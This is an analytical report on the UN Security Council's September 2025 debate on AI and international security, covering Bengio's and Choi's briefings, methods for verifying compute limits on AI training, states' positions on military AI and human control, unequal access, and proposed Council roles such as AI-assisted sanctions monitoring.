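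He wanted many more projects like that of LawZero, the non-profit organisation he had founded to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system intended to be safe by design and to check whether other AI systems meet safety requirements. He also wanted governments to have "substantial visibility and control" over advances in AI, where companies now make important decisions behind closed doors. He mentioned a call for international red lines that he and some 200 others had backed that week.

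Moving control of AI from companies to governments helps against a reckless company but not against a government that wants to dominate its neighbours, and Bengio had included countries among those who might gain too much power. His answer was international agreement, including on the goal that nobody should abuse AI to gain an unfair advantage. He thought such agreements would have to be verifiable, "because countries may not trust each other", and that verification would require new technology, as it had with nuclear weapons. He referred the Council to a brief by the Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists who advise the Secretary-General.

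### How two rivals could check a limit on AI training

Nobody can yet inspect an AI model directly and prove to another government that it is harmless, though this would be the most useful check. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), methods for understanding the inner workings of the most capable systems are not good enough for one party to demonstrate those workings to another. The Board therefore suggested checking the computing power, or "compute", that goes into them. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of compute, and the amount had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Unlike code and data, which anyone can copy, the chips that provide it are physical objects that sit in buildings and use electricity. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

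Suppose two rival states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. One of them has a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. (These are made-up figures, but realistic ones.) In a day, which has 86,400 seconds, the data centre can do

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ operations,

so it would need about 290 days at full load to reach the limit.

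In the reporting system the Board describes, the developer would first declare its plans to its government or an international body before a large training run. The company that owns the computers would check that notice before granting access. If the developer declared a 90-day run, the total would be about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the limit.

Meanwhile, inspectors from the other state have installed tamper-detecting power meters. After 400 days, the meters show that the chips were busy the whole time. The declared run took up 90 of those days. In the other 310, the chips could have performed about 1.07 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for a forbidden training run.

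The developer says it spent those 310 days answering customers' questions. A power meter cannot confirm this, because it measures how hard the chips worked, not what they worked on. Monitors on the cables between the chips can help a little, since training one large model usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data, while smaller groups can answer questions. For stronger evidence, the inspectors repeat random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match.

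*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this combination of checks. The declared work must be reproducible, and the computing it required must add up to the total that the sensors imply. If inspectors only repeated declared work, the developer could declare one small, genuine run and omit a large one. If they only compared totals, it could account for the 310 days with invented customers. The developer could also record a cryptographic fingerprint of each stage of the work as it happens, which would make later forgery harder because an altered file would no longer match.

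The developer will not want to hand its model to a foreign government, and its own government may forbid it. One of the Board's suggestions was a neutral data centre that the two states build and guard together. The inspectors could repeat the work there and leave knowing only whether it matched.

All of this is harder than the example suggests. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to detect data and code designed to fool the re-runs, and how to estimate the number of operations from the electricity used. If a developer convinced inspectors that its chips reached only 25 percent of their theoretical speed when they really reached 40 percent, it could hide more than a third of its computing.

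The meters are also useless in a building that nobody knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 top-end chips) but might miss smaller ones. The data centre in the example is right at that boundary. The paper also cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a violation came to need less computing power, finding hidden sites would fail first, while monitoring declared sites and tracking newly made chips would remain workable.

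Whether states could have such a system soon is disputed. The Scientific Advisory Board reported that expert estimates for building checks into the hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Baker and colleagues are fairly hopeful. They outline six largely separate approaches. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work) and could start with little preparation, but the technical ones could probably be evaded until research advances. Two of the group, Mauricio Baker and Miles Brundage, took part in the expert discussion behind the Board's brief, so the similarity between the two documents is not surprising.

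After Bengio's speech, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposed recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world as raw evidence of how the centre used its computers. This would avoid the need to monitor every chip. The method does not cover hidden data centres.

Even perfect measurement would show only that a developer had stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Baker and colleagues point out that it is a separate question whether such a rule prevents the harm that worries governments. They also warn that verification could expose secrets or centralise power, particularly if the same devices can switch chips off, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Verification helps only with states that would accept a limit if they could be sure others were keeping to it.

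### Choi's case for smaller models

Choi spoke after Bengio and criticized how the field of AI had developed, without mentioning weapons, war or loss of control. She said most of the money and effort in AI had gone into "scaling", or building systems with ever more data and computing power. In the written version of her briefing, *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All* (Choi, 2025), she acknowledged that scaling had produced impressive results but said it had also left the most advanced models in the hands of a few companies in a few countries. She thought this harmed science as well as fairness, because people without the resources to experiment cannot test different ideas.

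Computing power was still concentrated in July 2026, when the UN's Scientific Panel estimated in its preliminary report that the United States controlled around three-quarters of the capacity behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 percent, according to The Next Web (2026).

Choi wanted researchers to look for methods that do more with less. She described systems that learn from far less data, adapt through interaction and recognise what they do not know. She said children get their common sense from observing the world, not from reading endless text. She asked how one might design AI that learns this way, but did not say that anyone had done so.

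She also wanted AI to work in more languages. Leading models performed worse in many languages other than English and reflected narrow cultural assumptions. She argued that developers would have to change the training data, the models' training objectives and the tests used to judge them, because patching the gaps afterwards would not be enough. Choi did not connect this with the Council's work, but it is relevant there too. Several speakers hoped that AI would give early warning of violence, and a system that misunderstands the local language may miss a threat or report one that does not exist.

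She finished by asking governments and international bodies to fund three things. The first was risky research, because she said companies prefer work that pays off soon. The second was shared public infrastructure: open datasets in many languages, tests that take account of different cultures, and computers for universities and countries that otherwise have none. The third was fellowships, training and joint institutes. Li had asked for similar things nine months earlier. The advice was sensible, but the Security Council was an odd place to give it because the Council does not fund research.

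### More control or wider access

Bengio and Choi both objected to a few companies and countries controlling AI. Bengio feared what those few might do with it, so he wanted governments to supervise the most powerful developers. He also wanted the barriers to making chemical and biological weapons to stay high. Choi regretted what everyone else was missing, so she wanted many more developers and lower barriers to taking part in research.

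The disagreement has practical consequences for verification. The Scientific Advisory Board's case for monitoring computing power assumes that advanced AI needs a great deal of it and that few organisations have it. Choi hoped to make the first assumption untrue, which would probably make the second untrue as well. If her programme succeeded completely, so that a few hundred chips could do what now takes ten thousand, the data centre in the example could fit in an ordinary office building, and many more groups could afford one. This is close to the situation in which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail.

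It would be unfair to blame Choi for this. Koopmanschap and Barten say compute requirements may fall over time anyway, and companies have a strong commercial reason to make training cheaper. Giving up on small models would at best keep Bengio's kind of agreement workable a little longer.

Much of what Choi asked for would also not harm his plans. A modest model that helps nurses in Somali does not threaten international peace, and Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months. Shared public computers might make supervision easier, because their operators can see who uses them and for how long. Their aims conflict over small models that match the largest ones at dangerous tasks, such as designing a pathogen. Choi said she wanted to open "the frontier" to researchers and governments worldwide, but did not say whether any abilities should be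 an exception.

Bengio also wanted the whole world to share in the benefits of AI, and gave advances in medicine as an example. But a country can share a new drug without sharing the model that designed it. That would not have satisfied Choi, who wanted everyone, everywhere, to have a role in building AI as well as in receiving what it produces. This seems to be their main disagreement. It is partly about values, so more evidence about how dangerous the models are would narrow it but not end it.

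Guterres and Lee each raised concerns from both sides. Guterres asked for strict safeguards and fair access to computing power, and Lee warned of AI escaping human control and of the silicon curtain. Neither said whether a government should put safety or access first if it had to choose. After Bengio finished, Lee gave the floor to Choi.

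## September 2025: where states agreed and where they disagreed

The ministers and ambassadors who spoke after the briefers agreed on many points, but only in general terms. Nearly all said that AI could serve peace as well as war, that international law applied to its military use, and that people had to make the decisions about using force.

The first of these points was easy to support. Denmark's representative described how AI could help UN staff monitor a ceasefire. Software would analyse satellite, drone and sensor data as they arrived, track soldiers, vehicles and artillery, and send alerts without waiting for a manual report. An army could use much the same software to find artillery targets. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave one of the most optimistic speeches. Even he acknowledged that improper use of AI could erode deterrence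 and have destabilising effects, according to the United Nations transcript of the first afternoon.

Speakers agreed less on international law than they seemed to. Most cited the UN Charter, humanitarian law or human rights law, but Kratsios promised only that AI used for national security would meet the standards of privacy, civil liberties and transparency in American law. Russia's representative wanted AI developers to comply with national laws, but did not discuss what international law requires of an army that uses AI. Neither said that a human must decide on the use of force, although the Russian representative said that AI must never dominate humans. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said more clearly that AI should remain under human control and that states should prevent autonomous weapons that operate "without human intervention". Omissions in short speeches prove little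 about policy, but anyone drafting a common text would have had to ask Washington and Moscow about them.

Speakers also had different reasons for wanting people in charge. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said that a soldier may later feel guilt, while nobody can beg an algorithm to spare their family. Malta's representative thought that any such system was bound to be flawed, however refined, and that its decisions might be hard to explain. Costa Rica's foreign minister worried that faster decisions would lead to miscalculation. Singapore's Vivian Balakrishnan said that deterrence had always assumed a human opponent who had inhibitions and instinctively valued life, and that this assumption would no longer hold if states handed strategic decisions to machines.

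Some of these reasons would weaken if the technology improved. If AI made fewer mistakes than tired soldiers do, Malta's concern about flaws would be much weaker, and an army might even argue that it had a duty to use the machine. Pirc Musar's argument would still apply, because even an accurate machine cannot show mercy.

States also used different wording for human control over military AI. Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, wanted to prohibit military uses of AI without "meaningful human control". Türkiye's deputy foreign minister asked for "appropriate human involvement", which leaves more to each army's judgement, and did not want the rules to hamper research. Brazil's representative said humanitarian law already requires a human to make the final choice of a target. Israel's representative thought AI could help armies comply with that law, and Israel and India warned against stigmatising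 the technology. France agreed with Guterres that no weapon operating without any human control should make life-and-death decisions. Guterres wanted a treaty finished by 2026, but France wanted the expert talks on such weapons to continue after that year.

### What speakers said AI was doing in wars

Several governments said AI was already being used in current conflicts. Most of these governments were fighting in the conflicts or supporting one side, and their speeches contained little that an outsider could check.

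Asif said that the fighting between India and Pakistan was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions and fast, dual-capable cruise missiles against another. A loitering munition circles over an area before diving into a target. Some models can pick out a target such as a radar by themselves, while others wait for an operator's command, and Asif did not specify which kind he meant. A dual-capable missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the country under attack may not know which is coming. Asif concluded that AI shortens the time for decisions and makes it easier to start wars. He may be right, but part of his evidence was about missiles whose speed and ambiguity would be just as dangerous without AI.

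Sibi George, a senior foreign ministry official, replied for India the next day. He neither confirmed nor denied that India had used autonomous munitions. According to the United Nations transcript of 25 September, he said a country in India's neighbourhood had sponsored cross-border terrorism for decades "under the nuclear overhang", meaning while protected by its nuclear weapons. He added that responsible conduct should extend to all state policy. Pakistan's representative responded on the last day by accusing India of "reckless military adventurism", but neither country told the Council whether any weapon had chosen its own target.

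Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said his country used AI in air defence and to withstand Russian electronic warfare, and had begun testing it for clearing mines. Electronic warfare is a major reason armies want autonomous weapons, because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that recognises its target can carry on without the link. Cordula Droege, the chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the Council that autonomous weapons can attack where communications fail, but that their users may then be unable to understand or control the effects. Nearly all speakers wanted a person to remain in charge, but a drone that can operate without a radio link can also operate without human control.

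Sybiha wanted global rules for AI in weapons soon, and quoted his president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who had compared their urgency to that of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He also suggested that Russia might share its battlefield experience with North Korea or Iran, and said this was "probably already happening", but gave no evidence.

Lithuania's representative described Sky Fortress, a Ukrainian air defence system that detects incoming threats with acoustic sensors, identifies them with the help of AI, and matches each with a cost-effective countermeasure. Cost matters because an attacker using cheap drones gains whenever the defender fires an expensive missile at one. Such a system also raises fewer moral problems than most AI weapons because its targets are machines.

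Lithuania's representative said that Sky Fortress was saving thousands of lives. That is possible, but she did not explain the estimate, which depends on how many drones would have got through without the system and where they would have landed. She also said that AI helped Ukraine tell enemy combatants from civilians. Lithuania is a close supporter of Ukraine, so this claim needs independent evidence.

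Some of the other figures in the debate were not really about AI. Germany's state secretary said that Russia had attacked Kyiv in August with at least 600 drones and killed 25 civilians. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, mentioned more than 100,000 confirmed cyber incidents in his country in 2024. Drones and hackers can both operate without AI, and neither speaker said how many of the drones or incidents had involved it. The state secretary also acknowledged that the full impact of AI on the battlefield was still to come.

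Balakrishnan of Singapore, which had less of a stake in these wars, said that people often no longer had their fingers on the triggers. He explained that armies had to find and deal with many targets quickly, so they had handed the work to AI. He did not name a war or a weapon, and his phrase could mean either that a machine fires without human approval or that an officer approves a long list of targets drawn up by software. Droege warned that such approval could turn into "simple rubber stamping" because of automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a computer's recommendation.

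Reports about Gaza described the use of AI to select targets. Brazil's representative said that AI-generated lists "may have included" hundreds of civilians as legitimate targets, according to the UN transcript of the debate's last day. Malaysia's representative went further and accused Israel of deliberately using such technology to increase the destruction, citing outside sources that included UN experts and a June 2025 report by the UN's special rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territories. The representative also noted that technology made up 64 percent of Israeli exports, though that figure is weak evidence about weapons.

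Israel's representative regretted that some delegations had cynically politicised the debate. He said that technology was neutral and that states should use military AI in line with their obligations under international law. He did not mention the target lists, either to deny them or to explain how Israeli officers check what the software proposes.

Only Droege offered an independent check on any of these claims. She said the ICRC's delegates, who work on battlefields, had seen first-hand what new weapons did, as opposed to what their developers claimed. In the First World War, people had promoted chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and in the 1980s they had promoted blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. She said civilians had not fared better in today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts, where the ICRC had seen "the most appalling and indiscriminate devastation".

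This counts against the idea that AI has made war more precise. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the devastation, because an army that decides to bomb more will destroy more with any targeting method. The ICRC takes no side in the wars, but it has an interest in the outcome because it wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, probably described the evidence most fairly when he said there was a clear lack of empirical data on how much armies used AI in conflicts and what effect it had.

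### The African case on unequal access

The African members of the Council were more concerned than most about who would own the technology. *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, a United Nations press summary of the first afternoon, reports that Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, put internet coverage at 38 percent in Africa and more than 68 percent worldwide. He also said that Africa had 18 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of the capacity to store and process data.

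If the second pair of figures is right, the 82 percent of people who live outside Africa have at least 99 percent of the data capacity, or at least about 22 times as much per person as Africans have. The internet figures probably refer to people who use the internet. A larger share would live within reach of a signal, and better networks alone would not bring people online if they cannot afford access.

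Attaf also said that Africa would not accept becoming a "lab rat" for AI technologies. Kabba said Africans had suffered after every critical invention, citing gunpowder and the technology of the slave trade. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control both the technology and the data of the communities most affected. Kenya, which was not on the Council, said that developing countries supply raw data and talent while most of the computing power stays in the global north. As a result, it said, developing countries depend on foreign products and much of the economic value goes elsewhere.

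Kenya's minister for information, William Kabogo, said that closing the gap in AI capacity between countries was a matter of "shared security", not charity. Countries without their own experts are easier to spy on and manipulate, and a weakness in one country's networks can endanger others. That brings part of the problem within the Council's responsibilities, though a sceptic could reply that the gap is a development problem and belongs in the General Assembly. The security argument is more convincing for cybersecurity than for, say, a shortage of computers at universities.

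The Democratic Republic of the Congo made a more direct argument for the Council's involvement. Its minister for higher education said that her country faced a war over minerals used in AI hardware, and she wanted a digital system to trace them. Wars over territory are the Council's business, whatever the minerals are used for. Guterres had mentioned competition for minerals in general terms, but the minister described a war already under way.

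The United States and China offered different remedies. Kratsios said the United States would export complete packages of American AI technology and help allies and trading partners build "sovereign" AI systems on top of it. This could bring good AI to countries quickly, but it would do little about dependence, Mohamud's and Kabogo's main complaint, because buyers would still rely on American suppliers. Ma promised 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy for developing countries. Training gives people skills they can keep, although China has the same commercial interest in future customers.

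Belarus's foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, also spoke of a silicon curtain. Lee had used the phrase to warn of what might happen to unprepared countries, but Ryzhenkov said the West was building the curtain deliberately to gain a military advantage. Much of the language about unequal access could be read either way, so countries could endorse the same phrase while disagreeing about who was to blame.

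### Whether AI is the Council's business

Russia accepted that the UN should coordinate work on AI but opposed a role for the Security Council. Its representative found it hard to see how the "generic topic" of AI fitted the Council's mandate to maintain international peace and security. He asked the other members not to mistake this position for Russia's view of the UN as a whole, and he welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

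He had undermined his claim that the Council has no reason to discuss AI by describing its risks earlier in the same speech. He said AI might affect "the stability of the entire system of international relations". It could influence elections and disrupt critical infrastructure in other countries, he said, and the unequal spread of its benefits could lead to new conflicts. He also said that a race to develop AI without enough attention to safety could pose an existential risk to humanity.

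Russia has a point about the word "generic". AI that translates a menu does not threaten peace, and the Council would be overstepping if it claimed authority over all AI. But this is a reason to narrow the subject, which South Korea's concept note had already done by limiting the Council's role to its existing responsibilities. France's representative took a similar position, saying the Council should act consistently with other UN processes and only where it could add something on issues within its mandate, such as conflict prevention and peacekeeping.

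Balakrishnan answered the Russian objection better than any Council member did. He said that an incident involving AI could easily cause misunderstandings between states and escalate into outright conflict, and that the Council might then have to coordinate a response. If an AI system wrongly reported an incoming attack and a government fired back, a group of experts negotiating definitions in Geneva could not deal with the crisis within days. The Council has to respond to such crises whatever technology caused them, so its members have good reason to learn about AI in advance.

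Switzerland's representative reminded the meeting of the October 2024 statement on science, which Russia had accepted. The statement's cautious wording left Russia free to object to later meetings on AI. Still, it is difficult to justify objecting to AI, the branch of science that worries governments most, after accepting that science in general belongs in the Council's work.

Russia also repeated its old complaint about duplication, as Security Council Report had expected. The Russian representative admitted that the specialised bodies discussing military AI had not yet agreed on basic terms, and concluded that moving such sensitive subjects to the Council was premature. But if the expert group on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2016, still lacked a shared vocabulary after nine years, one could argue that the Council should not wait for it to finish. The Council would not find the definitions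 any easier, though, and it has less time and expertise to work on them.

### Fifteen states and everyone else

The objection about representation is more serious. Russia's representative said that Western states were over-represented in the fifteen-member Council and might use it to impose rules that preserved their technological lead. The broader bodies allowed all countries to take part as equals.

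In September 2025, five of the Security Council's fifteen members (Denmark, France, Greece, the United Kingdom and the United States) came from the UN's Western regional group, which contains about 15 percent of the UN's members. African states make up about 28 percent of the UN's members but held three seats, none of them permanent. The African governments that complained of having no say in how others develop AI could make a similar complaint about their representation on the Council.

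The West could not impose anything through the Council. Even with Slovenia and South Korea, which often side with them, the five Western members had only seven of the nine votes needed to pass a resolution, and Russia and China could veto one in any case. The real difficulty is that the Council's decisions bind all UN members, including almost 180 that have no vote on them. Under Article 24 of the Charter, the members agreed that the Council acts on their behalf. That is a good legal answer, but it may not reassure a country that expects to lose out under rules on AI.

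Governments with no particular sympathy for Moscow had similar doubts. Brazil's representative called the General Assembly the "appropriate forum for international policymaking" on AI. George said that states should discuss disarmament inclusively and transparently in the appropriate bodies, and named the UN Disarmament Commission, where all member states have a seat. Neither argued, as Russia did, that the whole subject lay outside the Council's mandate.

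Several speakers proposed dividing the work between the General Assembly and the Security Council. Balakrishnan wanted the two to complement each other, with the Council building on the Assembly's work on military AI. Canada's representative thought the Council could affirm how the Charter and international law apply to AI, and so help set priorities for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. This seems the most promising reply. The Assembly would write general rules, and the Council would deal with particular threats, much as it does with other weapons. It would not satisfy a government that distrusts the Council on principle, and Canada's version gives fifteen states a good deal of influence over what other states discuss.

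Russia's own record makes its concern for inclusiveness less convincing. Every UN member state has a vote in the General Assembly, and Russia was one of only two to vote against the Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI. Russia could reply that the text came out of summits it rejects. But it also favours the expert group on autonomous weapons, which works by consensus, so it seems to want a forum where every state can speak but Russia can block the result.

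### Who decides what is responsible

Lee had made "responsible use" the theme of his speech. Russia's representative objected that the phrase divides uses of AI into good and bad. As in April, Russia suspected that a small group of countries would decide which uses were good. Its representative also criticised the summits on military AI for leaving out most developing countries.

He wrongly included the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which was about the safety of civilian systems, among his examples of summits on the military use of AI. The military meetings were also less exclusive than he suggested. Kenya had co-hosted the second REAIM summit, and Pakistan, also a non-Western state, had hosted a regional consultation on military AI in Islamabad in June 2025 with South Korea, the Netherlands and Spain. His complaint was exaggerated but had some basis, since many countries had no part in drafting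 the summits' documents.

Mexico's deputy foreign minister, Enrique Ochoa, said it was "not enough to speak of responsible use" and that the phrase needed content that would guarantee respect for the law. He argued that states could not sensibly call the use of military AI responsible as long as nobody could be sure how it would behave. Armenia's deputy foreign minister similarly did not want to discuss the benefits of military AI until there was regulation and a common understanding among states.

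Russia feared that the word "responsible" would let powerful states condemn other countries' AI, while Mexico feared that it would let armies approve of their own. Both problems arise because the word is vague. To make it less so, Ochoa pointed to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to check whether a new weapon would break international law before using it. A government could then call its use of AI responsible only if it had carried out this review and the weapon had passed. The standard would come from a treaty that many countries have joined rather than from the summit organisers.

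This answers part of Russia's question. Each state carries out its own reviews, usually in secret, and may be lenient with itself. The United States has never ratified the protocol. Ochoa's proposal also covers weapons better than software that only advises a commander, such as the AI that produced the lists of targets in Gaza. But the question of who decides applies to any law, and states have usually still chosen to have laws.

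### The American objection

Kratsios objected to centralised control of AI by any international body, not just the Security Council. He argued that broad overregulation encourages power to concentrate, stifles innovation, and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He said a flourishing future depended on free citizens, prudent statesmen and independent nations.

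This argument has some merit. A body strong enough to control AI everywhere would hold enormous power, so people who worry about authoritarian governments have reason to worry about it too. Large companies can also comply with complicated rules more easily than small ones, so regulation can help the firms that already lead. American fears of the Council as an enforcer had some basis, since Antony Blinken had proposed roughly that role for it nine months earlier.

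Hardly anyone in the debate had asked for the centralised control that Kratsios opposed. The Scientific Panel only reports, and the Global Dialogue is a yearly discussion. Most of the states that wanted rules wanted each government to apply them at home. Kratsios's argument also neglects the possibility that power will concentrate without any regulation. Bengio had told the Council about an hour earlier that advanced AI might give a few companies or countries a decisive advantage.

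Kratsios's warning about destabilising uses of AI raises another problem for his position. The United States can make its own armed forces follow American standards, but not a rival's. If another country's AI makes war more likely, the United States has to deter that country, bargain with it or agree on rules. Kratsios favoured "dealmaking and diplomacy", which may work with allies who want American technology, but he did not explain what the United States would offer governments that would rather build their own.

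The objection also applies less to the Council than to almost any other international body. The United States has a veto there, so the Council could not impose control over American AI against its wishes. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, although most of the Assembly's resolutions are not binding. An American government concerned about sovereignty could reasonably prefer to discuss AI in the one place where it can block a decision. Kratsios might answer that even a modest text creates expectations, and that others would later use it to ask for more.

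### The members that wanted the Council involved

Ma called the Council's role "indispensable" for governing AI globally and for dealing with non-traditional security risks. His speech was warmer toward the Council than China's in December 2024, when Fu Cong proposed no task for it. Ma supported the Council exploring uses of AI in peacekeeping, and wanted it to pay attention to misuse by terrorists and criminal networks.

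He was just as interested in trade, and condemned decoupling (cutting supply chains) and "high fences around a small yard", a reference to the American policy of tightly restricting a few important technologies. He also told countries not to define national security too broadly. These remarks were probably criticism of the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

China has a case insofar as technology restrictions can also affect countries that threaten nobody. Several developing countries were concerned about technology barriers, and Venezuela's deputy minister likewise wanted cooperation without sanctions. The usual defence of export controls is that chips powerful enough for designing medicines can also be used for military research. Ma himself called on major powers to be prudent with military AI, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule that no country may withhold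 the hardware from another. The United States would have to condemn its own policy to support a Council text that adopted his view of technology barriers.

Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, had the largest ambitions for the Council. He said it must "rise to govern the age of AI" as it had once met the challenges of nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. The comparison overstates the Council's role in nuclear arms control, since the main limits on nuclear weapons came from treaties that states negotiated elsewhere. Mitsotakis also insisted that democracies had to invest in defensive AI because malign actors were racing ahead. He denied that this was a call for an arms race, but a rival that sees Greek or allied spending rise may not be able to tell that the spending is defensive.

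Pirc Musar was more definite about the Council's duty. She said the effects of AI on peace by their nature required Council action, and that Slovenia was willing to consider concrete measures. David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, warned of dangers ranging from new chemical and biological weapons to chatbots that stir up conflict. His remedy was "resilience", meaning that societies should learn to use AI and embed it safely. He mentioned Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, but did not propose a specific role for the Council.

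Denmark's representative welcomed the Council's engagement and looked forward to further discussion. Mohamud thought the Council should promote guidelines for the use of AI in security operations. Counting South Korea, the host, and France, whose support was more limited, eight members wanted the Council to be involved in some way.

Algeria, Guyana, Pakistan, Panama and Sierra Leone are harder to place. Attaf valued the session as a sign of growing awareness, and Guyana's foreign minister, Hugh Todd, shared the African concern about unequal benefits. Asif wanted AI governance to rest on the legitimacy of the United Nations system. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework, and Kabba called for one that would limit the power of a few countries and companies. These positions are equally compatible with giving the Council a role and with leaving the rules to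 the General Assembly. If one of the five had joined the eight, they would have had the nine votes needed to adopt a resolution on AI, provided they agreed on its contents and no permanent member vetoed it.

### Two obstacles to a resolution

The United States and Russia could each veto such a resolution, and meeting one's objection would have done little to meet the other's. Russia accepted that the world needs agreements on AI but objected to making them in the Council. The United States objected to international control of AI by any body.

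If a Council resolution referred AI to the General Assembly and asked all states to negotiate common rules there, Russia might accept it because every country would take part. The United States would probably object, because the resolution would promote the global governance that Kratsios had just rejected. A resolution that left out common rules and praised national standards, voluntary cooperation and trade in AI might satisfy the United States, but Russia would see it as favouring the countries with the most advanced technology. China might also object unless the resolution condemned export controls.

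A vague text might have avoided both the US and Russian objections, as the October 2024 statement on science did by never mentioning AI. Neither government said outright that it would veto a resolution, and both could have abstained. They would also have had less to object to in a resolution about a threat the Council already deals with, such as terrorism. The United States could have treated a measure against terrorists who use AI as counter-terrorism that imposed no controls on any country's AI industry, and Russia would have struggled to argue that terrorism lies outside the Council's mandate.

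## September 2025: what states proposed the Council should do

South Korea had asked what the Council could do about AI with its existing tools. Many speakers answered only that the Council's role was vital or irreplaceable. The specific proposals differed widely. Slovenia wanted the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly, while Morocco wanted rules modelled on resolution 1540, which binds every country.

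Council members generally asked for less than non-members did. Members Slovenia, Sierra Leone, Guyana and Denmark wanted better information or better tools. The proposals for sanctions, prohibitions and new law came from non-members Lithuania, Guatemala and Morocco. One possible reason is that a member that calls for a resolution, unlike a non-member, may have to draft it and find nine votes.

Most states from outside the Council spoke at the two resumed sittings. The second was on 26 September, although the video is labelled otherwise. The chair ended the first by suspending the meeting until 10 a.m. on 26 September, and United Nations' *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025), the data file for the last sitting, gives the same time.

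### Briefings, a map and a group of experts

Slovenia's request for regular briefings by the Secretary-General would require the least effort. Until then, each of the Council's formal meetings on AI had depended on a presiding state that cared about the subject. Regular briefings would let the Council discuss AI without any state having to devote a signature event to it. The Council already does this with some other threats. Since 2016 the Secretary-General has reported to it regularly on Islamic State, as a resolution requires. But such briefings could become a ritual, each followed by fifteen prepared statements.

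Musa Timothy Kabba of Sierra Leone, who had pointed out how little data there was on military AI, wanted it mapped worldwide. The UN has something similar for conventional weapons, a register to which states voluntarily report their imports and exports of tanks, combat aircraft and other large arms. Military AI is harder to report than tanks, because a software update can turn a drone that needs a pilot into one that picks its own targets, and armies like to keep such abilities secret. A realistic map would probably cover practices more than equipment, such as which countries let AI suggest targets and which review new weapons before using them. Even that would be an improvement on Guterres's June 2025 report, which summarised governments' opinions.

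Burundi's foreign minister, Edouard Bizimana, wanted the Council to encourage an international expert mechanism on the risks AI poses to peace, working with UN agencies, research centres and governments. Yi Zeng had suggested a Council working group in 2023 without success. The General Assembly set up the UN's new Scientific Panel for the non-military domain, so another body would have to assess targeting software and autonomous weapons.

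Mexico's Enrique Ochoa had a similar idea. He wanted the Council to foster technical and legal discussions of specific risks, including biases that affect countries with less technology, without duplicating work elsewhere. Avoiding duplication would be hard, since states already debate almost every aspect of military AI in other forums.

### AI for peacekeepers and sanctions monitors

A second group of proposals concerned the UN's own use of AI. Denmark gave the example of monitoring ceasefires. Vivian Balakrishnan of Singapore said predictive software could help peacekeepers choose patrol routes and help aid agencies anticipate where people would flee, according to the UN transcript of 25 September. The Philippine foreign secretary, Maria Theresa Lazaro, mentioned threat assessment, counter-terrorism and, like Guyana, sanctions monitoring.

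The Council usually appoints a small panel of experts to find out who is breaking its sanctions. Part of their work is comparing large quantities of records, which software does well. For example, a tanker might switch off its transponder while it takes on forbidden oil from another ship at sea. A program could compare satellite images with transponder signals and list every ship that appears only in the images. It could also search company registers for apparently unrelated firms controlled by the same person.

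The difficulty is that most ships are innocent. Imagine that a program screens 50,000 ships, of which 50 are smuggling, and that it catches 90 percent of the smugglers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. (These are made-up figures.) The list will contain

50 × 0.9 = 45 smugglers and 49,950 × 0.01 ≈ 500 innocent ships,

so roughly eleven of every twelve names on it will be wrong. This is still very useful, because the experts now have about 545 ships to examine instead of 50,000. But they do have to examine them, and the Council could not fairly punish a shipowner because of the list alone.

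Better software also would not remove the main political obstacle, which is that a permanent member can veto sanctions monitoring. The panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea had found many violations, but Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024, and it closed a month later.

Rwanda supplies a large number of UN peacekeepers, and its foreign minister, Olivier Nduhungirehe, supported AI that warns them of threats. But he was concerned that with weak rules, difficult politics in host countries and a wide technological gap between rich and poor states, AI in peacekeeping "may cause greater insecurity".

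A mission that films villages from the air and records people's movements collects information that an armed group would want. The host government may regard its sensors as spying and restrict where the mission can go. Software that predicts violence from past reports will also tend to send patrols to places where people have telephones and speak a language it handles well, and a remote district may look peaceful because nobody there can report an attack. Lazaro wanted strong oversight of any AI used to carry out a peacekeeping mandate. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, warned against becoming too dependent on such tools.

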